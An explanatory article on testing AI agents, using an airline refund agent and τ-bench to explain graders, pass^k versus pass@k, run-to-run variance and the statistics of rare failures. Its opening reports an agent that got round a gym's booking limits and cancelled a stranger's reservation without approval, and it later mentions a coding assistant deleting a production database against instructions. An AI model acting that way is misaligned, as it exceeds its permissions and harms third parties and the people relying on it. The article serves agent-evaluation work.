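# Testing AI agents repeatedly and in depth as their autonomy grows

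## What an AI agent is, and what a test of one consists of

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over several steps by calling tools and reacting to what they return. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a booking database or a payment system. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answers, an agent acts directly, so its mistakes end up in calendars, bank accounts and customer records. Testing an agent means giving it tasks under controlled conditions and checking what it did. How much testing it needs depends largely on how much of its work a person will still review.

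On 10 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported a small example of such a mistake. A man identified as Andrew had been booking morning gym classes through OpenClaw, a program that connects an AI model to a person's apps and accounts. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reported that the agent got round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explained that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from cancelling another's reservation, and that the agent tried to cancel the reservation of the person at the top of the list. Andrew moved from fourth place to third. When he asked the agent to put the other person back, it could not. On 11 August the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's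 cyber-security agency, noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and advised people to keep agents to low-risk tasks (ASD, 2026).

The story rests largely on Andrew's own account, and he works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories will usually refuse to do this sort of thing. The case is still useful for people who test agents, because the agent did what Andrew literally asked and moved him up the list. It would have passed a test that checked only his place on that list.

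### One refund, step by step

A more ordinary and well-documented example is an airline's customer-service agent that can cancel bookings and issue refunds. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests such agents in a mock airline with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has thirteen tools. Six change the database, for instance by booking a flight, cancelling a reservation or sending a compensation certificate. The other seven look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

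It also gets a written policy. Customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they can still cancel business-class tickets, but they can cancel economy and basic economy tickets only if they bought travel insurance and are cancelling for health or weather reasons, which the insurance covers. If the customer has already flown part of the trip, the agent must pass the case to a person.

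The cancellation tool checks none of this, so if the agent calls it on a ticket that does not qualify, the tool cancels the ticket anyway. Yao and colleagues did build some rules into the software (a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error message), but for cancellations, only the model's reading of the policy can prevent a customer with a sad story from getting an improper refund.

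Suppose a customer writes that she is ill and wants a refund for an economy flight she booked nine days ago. The model cannot see the database, so it asks for her user ID and reservation number. It then writes a tool call, a line of structured text that names a tool and the reservation to look up. The software around the model executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The result shows an economy booking with insurance and no flights taken yet. She booked more than 24 hours ago and the airline is still operating the flight, so she qualifies for a refund only through her insurance, which covers illness. As the policy requires, the agent lists what it is about to do and asks for an explicit yes. Once she agrees, the model calls the cancellation tool, which changes the database. The agent tells her to expect the refund on her original card in five to seven business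 days.

That whole attempt, from her first message to the agent's last, is called a run. The trajectory is the full record of the run: what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, calls a run a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript" and a scaffold an "agent harness".

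The scaffold matters because a model by itself only produces text. As Anthropic points out, anyone who tests an agent is testing the model and the scaffold together. The mock airline's simple scaffold puts the policy at the top of the model's instructions, lets the model either write to the customer or call a tool at each turn, and stops the run after 30 actions. A different scaffold might re-check the insurance before every cancellation, and the same model would then make different mistakes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the Princeton researchers Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with a single scaffold for each set of tasks, and they warn that other scaffolds could give quite different results.

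### What a test contains

A test of the refund agent specifies a task, the starting state of the database, the tools the agent may use, and a grader (the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded).

A second language model plays the customer, because hiring people for thousands of conversations is impractical. It follows a script that the agent never sees. In one airline script, a woman wants to fly from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 in the morning, with three bags and no insurance. She would like to pay with her two travel certificates, but the airline accepts only one per booking, so the script says she would then prefer to use the larger one and put the remainder on a particular card. The correct booking is a one-stop itinerary at $255, with $250 from the certificate and $5 from the card. The scripts are this detailed because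 Yao and colleagues wanted each one to allow exactly one correct final state of the database. They ran drafts with an earlier agent, read the trajectories and rewrote each script until they found no ambiguity left.

With a single correct end state, grading becomes simple. The score for a run is the product of two factors, each either 0 or 1:

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output)

The first factor is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one. The second is 1 only if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the customer needed, such as a price she had asked about. If either factor is zero, the run fails. The main attraction of this method is that the agent's own report of success does not affect the first factor. In Anthropic's example, an agent can announce that it has booked a flight, but the test checks whether a reservation exists in the database.

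Comparing the entire database, not just the one customer's record, also catches side effects. A grader of this kind would have failed the gym agent, because the stranger's missing entry would have shown up as a difference. But it can't detect anything that leaves no mark in the database. If the refund agent cancels the right ticket without waiting for the customer to confirm, it breaks the policy and still passes. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a good run.

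For that reason many testers grade the trajectory as well as the outcome. Anthropic's sketch of a refund test combines several graders. Code checks that the support ticket is closed and the refund processed, then checks the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than $100. A language model with a written rubric judges whether the agent explained the resolution clearly and based its answer on the actual policy. The conversation may not exceed ten turns. Code is cheap and repeatable but rejects valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A model can grade open-ended answers but may grade the same answer differently the second time, so testers have to calibrate it against human judgement. Human experts set the standard but are too slow and expensive to read everything.

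Government testers have adopted the same practice. After several countries tested agents together, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published lessons from the exercise, including that assessing trajectories is as important as assessing outcomes. In October 2026, Singapore's regulator released a starter kit for testing agents that covers both whether an agent reached the right result and how it got there, including the data it accessed and whether it kept to its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*).

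Graders can also be wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a successor to τ-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected answer. A 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 original τ-bench airline tasks, including incorrect answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' success rates rose significantly, so scores on the full set had partly reflected errors in the tasks.

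### From many tasks to one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. To produce a score for the airline, testers run the agent on each task several times, calculate the share of runs that succeeded (*c* successes in *n* runs gives *c*/*n*), and average those shares over all the tasks. This single percentage is convenient for ranking models, but it leaves out much that an airline would want to know.

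Two airline refund agents can both score 80% on the same 50 tasks but differ in reliability. The first completes 40 of the tasks every time and never completes the other ten. The second is able to complete all 50, but succeeds at each only four times out of five. The airline can find out which ten kinds of request the first agent fails and send those to its staff, but there is no kind of request it can safely leave to the second agent without supervision.

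Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time, and the second agent is more capable. Reliability is how dependably an agent does it over repeated runs and changed conditions. The first agent looks more reliable, at least over repeated runs. The average does not show this difference, which is one reason Yao and colleagues also report pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs at a task succeed.

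Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability further into four parts, following the practice of fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The refund agent would be consistent if it gave the same decision when the same case came up twice, and robust if it still gave that decision when the customer phrased the request differently or a tool timed out. It would be predictable if its stated confidence were a good guide to whether it was right, so that staff knew which cases to check. They define safety narrowly, as a limit on how much damage the failures do. A benchmark score counts a clumsy sentence and a refund to the wrong person as one failure each. On the customer-service tasks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

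Their measurements suggest that agents can become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. The 15 models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Success rates climbed steeply over that period, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on customer service and almost none on a benchmark of general research tasks. They also cite a 2025 incident in which the software company Replit's coding assistant, whose ability to work with databases was not in doubt, deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

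Reliability would stop being a separate concern if agents became so capable that they rarely failed and the pattern of their failures no longer mattered. In *New Paper*, an essay for general readers on the same research, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put that point somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999% success for agents working alone where the stakes are high. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it, but acknowledge that this is a judgement about the future. It makes little difference to an airline choosing an agent today, since an agent that succeeds 80% of the time is far below the threshold.

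That argument depends largely on the words "working alone". Autonomy is how much an agent may do, and how consequential its actions may be, before a person checks them. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten can help a clerk who approves each refund, but can be unacceptable if it issues refunds without approval.

Rabanser and colleagues compare a single benchmark run to stress-testing a car once, in perfect weather, and declaring it safe. One successful test of the refund agent proves little for similar reasons. The model's output varies from run to run, so the success may have been luck. The test used one customer, one phrasing of the request and tools that all worked, but real requests will arrive under other conditions. The airline may also later replace the model, rewrite the policy or change a tool, and the agent in service would then differ from the one that passed.

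## Running the same task many times

If a tester gives the refund agent the same case ten times, with the same customer script and database, the agent may well handle it in several different ways. Often only the wording changes, but the agent may also grant the refund in some runs and refuse it in others. Rabanser and colleagues count this kind of consistency as one part of reliability. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) point out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most research papers on agents report a score from a single run per task, which cannot show whether an agent is consistent.

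### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each time, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. In theory, an agent at temperature 0 should therefore do exactly the same thing each time it runs the same task.

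In practice, a model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many users' requests the provider processes together in a batch. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference is enough to change which one ranks first. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) lists two more causes: providers may store the model's numbers at lower precision (quantization), and they spread requests over many machines.

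Other differences come from the agent's surroundings. A tool may respond late or return search results in a different order. In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues set the agent's temperature to 0 but the simulated customer's to 1, so the customer phrases the same request differently each time. They wanted this variation because a good agent should reach the same decision through different conversations. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) instead uses simulated tools that always return the same answer, so any remaining variation must come from the model. It cites an earlier study in which question-answering agents took two to four different sequences of actions per ten runs and inconsistency predicted failure.

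### How a small difference grows

An agent reads its earlier output and the results of its tool calls before deciding what to do next, so one different token can change everything after it. Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which an agent had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework, so that programs could loop directly over the pages of a long list. Two runs of the same agent, both at temperature 0, began with 93 identical tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check".

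The first run then searched inside a single file, and the second searched the whole directory. The first found the right file but inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second looked at more of the code, found the correct place and completed the task.

Runs of the same task usually diverge very early, with the median split across the study coming within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the model's recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 delayed the split but didn't prevent it.

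Two runs can differ early on and both be fine. For example, the refund agent might look up the customer's profile first in one run and her reservation first in the next. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that counts late differences more heavily than early ones, because an agent is often still gathering information at the start. Runs that still differ when the agent cancels a ticket are more worrying.

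How a run ends also matters, because an airline would prefer an agent that sometimes gives up to one that sometimes refunds the wrong ticket. *ARIA* (2026), which describes an agent that tests the screens and menus in cars, repeated six scenarios five times each. Scenarios of one to three steps came out the same every time, while those of more than seven steps varied. But the agent never called the same feature working in one run and broken in another. The runs that differed had hit an error or run out of steps. Six scenarios are too few to support a firm conclusion.

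### Sixty thousand runs on 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much this affects a benchmark score. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. For each problem, the agent gets a report posted on the code-sharing site GitHub and has to change the code so that automated tests pass.

They tested three models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized model popular with researchers, DeepSWE-preview is the same model after further training on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from the French company Mistral. They combined each model with two scaffolds. One was R2E-Gym, which had been used to train DeepSWE-preview. They wrote the other, nano-agent, themselves so that they could be sure no model had trained on it. They ran each combination at two temperatures, 0 and the model developer's recommended setting, which made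 twelve configurations. They ran each configuration ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs and 1.88 million tool calls.

The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Devstral-2 with nano-agent, at temperature 0, scored 60.6% in its worst run and 66.6% in its best, though nothing had changed between runs. A developer who got the low score first, changed a line of the instructions, and then got the high score could have attributed the six-point gain to the edit.

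The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, so a gain of two or three points between single runs may be due entirely to chance. The KTH team calculated that detecting a true two-point gain with reasonable confidence takes about nine runs of each agent.

Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation did not shrink in any of the six pairings of model and scaffold, and it grew in four, though this growth may not be real because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's scores. With nano-agent, the model averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings.

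The choice of scaffold mattered far more than luck. Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym.

These were open models doing one kind of work, and stronger models seem to be more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, running them three times on a weaker model, Luna, and three times on a stronger one, Sol. With the stronger model, the share of cases an agent solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher, but the share it solved in some runs and missed in others fell from about a third to 7 or 8%. On the weaker model, one agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs while another scored between 66% and 71%, so a single run of each could have put either one ahead.

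A score averaged over 500 tasks can stay steady even when results on individual tasks vary, because good and bad luck on separate tasks largely cancel out. The three models in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* had fairly stable overall pass rates, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.2 points over three runs. Yet more than a fifth of individual tasks passed in some runs and failed in others for two of the models, compared with 7% for the third, Claude Sonnet 4.5. An airline's monthly success rate could likewise stay the same while the outcome of many individual refunds depended on chance.

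### Two ways to score repeated runs

Testers who have repeated runs can report a second measure beside pass^k. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, where pass^k requires all of them to. Both are averages over tasks. If a tester runs a task *m* times and *c* runs succeed, the standard estimates for that task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

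C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, out of the *m*, in which every run succeeded. The pass@k formula gives one minus the share of groups in which every run failed.

Suppose the refund agent handles a case correctly in seven of ten runs, and the airline wants to estimate how it would do over three attempts. There are 120 ways to pick three runs from ten. All three runs succeeded in 35 of them, so pass^3 is 29.2%. At least one succeeded in 119, so pass@3 is 99.2%.

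Cubing the observed success rate gives too high an estimate of pass^3 on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If an agent's true chance of succeeding at a task is 60%, its true pass^3 is 21.6%. Over many ten-run tests, cubing the success rate would give an average estimate of 25.9%, while the counting formula would average exactly 21.6%.

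Pass@k suits work where a failed attempt does little harm and successful attempts can be identified. It became standard in code generation, where automated tests are used to check the results. Pass^k suits customer service, where every attempt involves a real customer. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. As *k* grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

The size of the gap depends on how an agent's successes are spread across the tasks. The table compares two of the agents from the KTH study with the earlier pair of refund agents, one that always solves the same tasks and one that has the same chance of success on every task. Both refund agents here average 60% instead of 80%.

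| Agent | Average | pass^5 | pass@5 | Average to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 7.8% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 7.8% | 99% | 7.8% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 52.9% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 76.2% | 10.3% |

The last column estimates pass^5 from the average success rate alone. For DeepSWE-preview the estimate is 0.5%, which would mean that the agent almost never solves a problem five times in a row. The measured figure was about thirty times higher. The estimate is reliable only if every task is equally hard for the agent, and real tasks vary in difficulty. DeepSWE-preview solves some problems nearly every time, which keeps pass^5 up even if it does badly on the rest. For retries, the same method overestimates success. It predicts a pass@5 of 88%, but the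 measured figure was 52.9% because there are many problems that the agent hardly ever solves.

The average success rate raised to the fifth power is the chance that five customers with unrelated requests, drawn at random, all get the right result. That chance is 7.8% for both 60% agents. Pass^k instead measures how reliably an agent handles the same request when it is repeated, so it doesn't replace an estimate of how many customers the agent will fail in a day.

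### From τ-bench to current scores

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024 to find out whether an agent could stay consistent over millions of conversations. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed 61% of the online shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 there was below 25%. On the airline tasks, which have more complicated rules, it averaged 35%.

Newer models do better, even on harder tests. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, running each task 20 times. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance and two internal support desks, and some involve refunds. The grading is similar to τ-bench's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4% but solved only 17.6% of the tasks every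 time. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time.

Claude Opus 5's score fell less over 20 attempts than GPT-4o's had over eight. The tasks are different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the best agents have become more consistent. The gaps between current models are still large, and larger than the averages show. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the τ-bench tests in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^k by the average success rate. Using the scores from Li and colleagues, that ratio is 71% for Claude Opus 5, 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. The ratio doesn't measure how much an agent can do, so it is useful only alongside the average. An agent that solved one task every time and failed all the others would get 100%.

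On harder tasks, agents still fail too often for consistency to be the main problem. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a banking domain to τ-bench, with policies spread across about 700 documents. In March 2026 the best agent completed 25.5% of the tasks on average, and no agent had a pass^4 above 13.4%. Giving the agents the right documents raised the best average only to 39.7%.

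The choice of measure can also change which agent ranks first. On CAR-bench's public *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.6 on average success by 68% to 67%, but Claude Opus 4.6 leads on pass^3 by 58% to 53%.

Some leaderboards now include repeated runs. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, entrants run each task five times, and the leaderboard shows a margin of error beside each score. In mid-2026 the top two entries scored 83.4% and 83.1%, each plus or minus about two points, so readers could see that there was no clear winner.

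Training can make an agent more consistent without teaching it to do anything new. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on business tasks. Its average score on the banking-support tasks rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But when both versions had five attempts at each task across the whole benchmark, the difference between them was no longer statistically significant, and at 20 attempts they were almost level. The trained model had mostly become more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Its results improved on 69 of the 104 banking tasks but declined on 28. An airline that switched to the better-scoring version could therefore find that a kind of refund that used to work now fails more often.

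### What makes computer-use agents inconsistent

Some agents operate a computer much as a person does, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why these agents are so inconsistent, using OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs and websites. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, and about 36% in all ten.

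Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first tried removing the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose results do not depend on batch size. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for a Qwen model. For all three, Pass^3 was still far below the average success rate, so some of the variation presumably came from the computer they were operating. Having each agent write a plan once and reuse it in every run brought the Qwen model back to roughly where it had started and improved the other two little further. The researchers suggest that some randomness helps an agent adapt when the screen looks slightly different, which fits the Qwen model's results but not those of the other two, which did better without it.

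The rest of the study used three stronger models. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks the agent solved in all three runs.

| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Cosmetic changes to the desktop | 41.6% | 55.7% | 35.5% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries, told only "that failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
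| Retries, told what was wrong | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified, with a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, with the plan revised once | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

Cosmetic changes, such as new wallpaper, a larger cursor or another time zone, made a statistically significant difference only for Claude. Unclear instructions had a larger effect. One task, for example, was to make Times New Roman the default font. An agent could reasonably change the default for the open document or for all future documents, but only the second passed. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a model rewrite the instructions to spell out what the grader would check, GPT-5's pass^3 rose by 12 points.

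Part of that gain, however, comes from fitting the agent to the grader's mistakes, which can make a reliable agent look unreliable. In one task the user asked for the addresses of five self-service visa machines, but the grader mistakenly accepted only three. The rewritten instruction asked for three, and the agents went from failing every time to passing every time. The original agents had done what the user wanted. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues checked the rewritten tasks for instructions that had become impossible or far too easy, and corrected 25 of the 361 by hand, but they kept this one as an example of improvement.

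Letting the agent ask questions would be more realistic than rewriting every request, and the study tested something close to this. After a failed attempt, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong, and the agent could try again up to five times. This worked best for Claude and Kimi, and for all three models it worked much better than a message saying only that the attempt had failed. However, the simulated user knew what the grader was checking for, while real users can explain only what they have noticed. The refund agent should ask before acting, because a customer who says "no, I meant the other flight" after the cancellation is too late to prevent the mistake.

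The last remedy was to learn from earlier runs. A model compared successful and failed attempts at a task and wrote a plan for the next ones. This helped GPT-5 and Kimi but made Claude perform worse. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suspect that Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects don't show up in the screenshots the plan-writing model had to work from. The method also required knowing which earlier runs had really succeeded.

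### When variation is useful

In software engineering, variation between attempts is an advantage when automated tests can show which attempt works. If five attempts at fixing a bug differ, the engineer can keep the one that works and discard the rest. DeepSWE-preview went from 34.4% with one attempt to 52.9% with five, and the largest such gain in the KTH study was 24.9 points. Qwen3.8-27B, which was very inconsistent, solved nearly nine in ten business tasks when it had 20 tries. For work that can be checked this way, an inconsistent agent that can solve many different tasks can be more useful than a consistent one that can solve fewer.

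The argument depends on having a way to check which runs succeeded, and pass@k assumes that this check is perfect. A benchmark has an answer key, but an airline has none for a live customer's request. The airline also can't assume that a run succeeded because it ended normally. Li and colleagues found that many failed runs did so after making valid changes to the records, so they looked like successes from the outside. Ordinary code can confirm that a ticket has insurance or that the customer booked it within 24 hours, but not whether she wanted to cancel both flights or only the return.

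The failed attempts also have to be harmless. Li and colleagues restored the database to its starting state before every run, but an airline can't always undo its agent's mistakes, because it may already have sold the seat that the agent cancelled. Yao and colleagues left out methods in which an agent reflects on a failure and tries again, because a real agent gets one chance to serve the customer. An airline could let its agent make several attempts on a copy of the database and carry out just one of them. This would prevent the damage but take more computing and time, and someone or something would still have to choose which attempt to carry out.

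The airline could compare the attempts with each other, paying the refund if all five drafts approve it and passing the case to a clerk if they disagree. This method requires no answer key, and the finding that inconsistency predicts failure supports it. However, it can't catch an agent that is wrong in the same way every time. In the data-processing tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the three models, with the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of the tasks, but that figure includes the 28% of tasks that it failed every time.

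## How many runs it takes to show that failure is rare

Suppose the refund agent handles one randomly chosen request correctly. Testers usually work at 95% confidence, which means they rule out only those success rates that would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. An agent that handles 5% of requests correctly would pass this one-request test 5% of the time, so a single success rules out only success rates below 5%.

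A few more successes help less than most people expect. If the runs are independent and the agent's true success rate is *s*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *s*^*n*. The lowest success rate that testers can't rule out is the one at which this chance equals 5%:

*s*^*n* = 0.05, so *s* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five runs, *s* is 0.549. Five successes in a row therefore rule out only success rates below 55%, so an agent that mishandles four in ten customers could still pass the test.

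### The rule of three

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate, *p*, after a test with no failures. Since *p* is 1 − *s*:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, and *n* clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

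If one run fails, testers need about 4.74/*p* runs in total, 58% more than if none had failed. This is the value of *n* at which the chance of seeing *at most one* failure, (1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), is 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | 47,437 |

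An airline that planned 299 runs and saw one failure can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. It can continue to 473 runs and use the table only if it planned to do so before the test began.

The agent's true failure rate also has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

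These numbers are large compared with the tests people run. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, and an agent that completed every one of them once could still have a failure rate of 5.8%. At an airline with 10,000 refund requests a month, that would be 580 mistakes a month. This assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the failure rate could be twice as high.

### Why repeats are not new tasks

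The rule of three applies only to independent runs, each on a request drawn at random from those the airline will receive, so it doesn't cover ten runs of the same request. An agent that misunderstands the insurance rule will probably get a sick customer's case wrong every time, while an agent that understands it may pass all ten runs and still mishandle a customer who has already flown half the trip.

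How much repeats are worth depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for an agent that always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, and 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task. If testers run each task *m* times, for *n* runs in total, those runs carry about as much information about the average failure rate as this many independent ones:

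*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between runs of the same task, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182 independent runs. More repeats of each task would add little, because the effective sample size can never exceed 100/ρ, which here is 200.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. The spread of scores that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies a ρ of about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and about 0.7 for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. But testers can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, since all the outcomes are the same. A cautious tester would then assume ρ is 1 and count only the tasks.

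Different tasks can overlap too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error (the usual measure of a score's uncertainty) was three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as a thousand independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%. An airline that asks a language model to write 20 variations on each of 50 customer scripts should treat them as 50 groups, not 1,000 separate tasks. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, can calculate standard errors for grouped data.

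### More tasks or more repeats

Suppose the airline can afford 1,000 runs and ρ is 0.5. The table shows what different ways of spending them would buy.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Equivalent independent runs | Limit on the failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 3.1% |

If the airline can easily write new tasks, it should therefore run each one once. But good tasks take a lot of work to write, and when their number is fixed, a few repeats are worthwhile. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Running every question twice then cuts the variance of the average score by a third, running it four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds.

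An airline that wants to know its agent's pass^5 also needs at least five runs of each task, however many tasks it has.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a shortcut for removing the noise, because it can change the score being measured. For example, if a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions, it averages 67% at its normal temperature. At temperature 0 it always gives its likelier answer, which is correct for every question where the chance was above one half, so the average rises to 75%.

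### Comparing two agents

An airline often wants to know instead whether a new agent is better than the one it has. Testers can use power analysis to calculate, before they start, how many tasks they need to detect a difference of a given size. They commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and require an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

Say the present agent succeeds on 80% of requests and the airline hopes that the new one succeeds on 83%. If each agent gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent is:

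*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.83 × 0.17) / 0.03² ≈ 2,600

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the two error rates. The bracket after them is the variance of the two agents' results on a single task, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed.

Giving both agents the same tasks takes far fewer runs. Many tasks are easy for both or hard for both, and these add nothing to the difference between the agents. If the new agent alone succeeds on 6.5% of tasks and the old one alone on 3.5%, the variance falls from 0.30 to 0.099 and about 860 tasks are enough.

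Miller gives a general formula for tests like this, in which agents A and B each run every task *K* times:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B) / δ²

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the two numbers from the normal distribution and δ is the difference to detect. The term ω² measures how much the gap between the agents varies from task to task, and each σ² measures how much one agent's result varies when it repeats a task. Repeats shrink only the σ² terms. With no variation between repeats and ω² = 1/9, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. That correlation in fact gives 1/12, and about 730 questions.)

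In another of Miller's examples, the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect is 13.2 points with 198 tasks and one run of each. Running each task ten times lowers it to 7.5 points. By the same formula, spending those 1,980 runs on 1,980 different tasks would lower it to 4.2 points. With only 50 tasks, the size of the τ-bench airline set, it would be about 13 points even with unlimited repeats.

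The KTH study's figures of nine runs per agent to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain apply only to comparing agents on the same 500 tasks. They are therefore less encouraging than they look for an airline, which wants to know which agent is better on requests that aren't in any test.

Comparing two low failure rates takes even more runs. The airline would need about 4,700 independent runs each of the old and new agents to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

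### Reliability that testing cannot show

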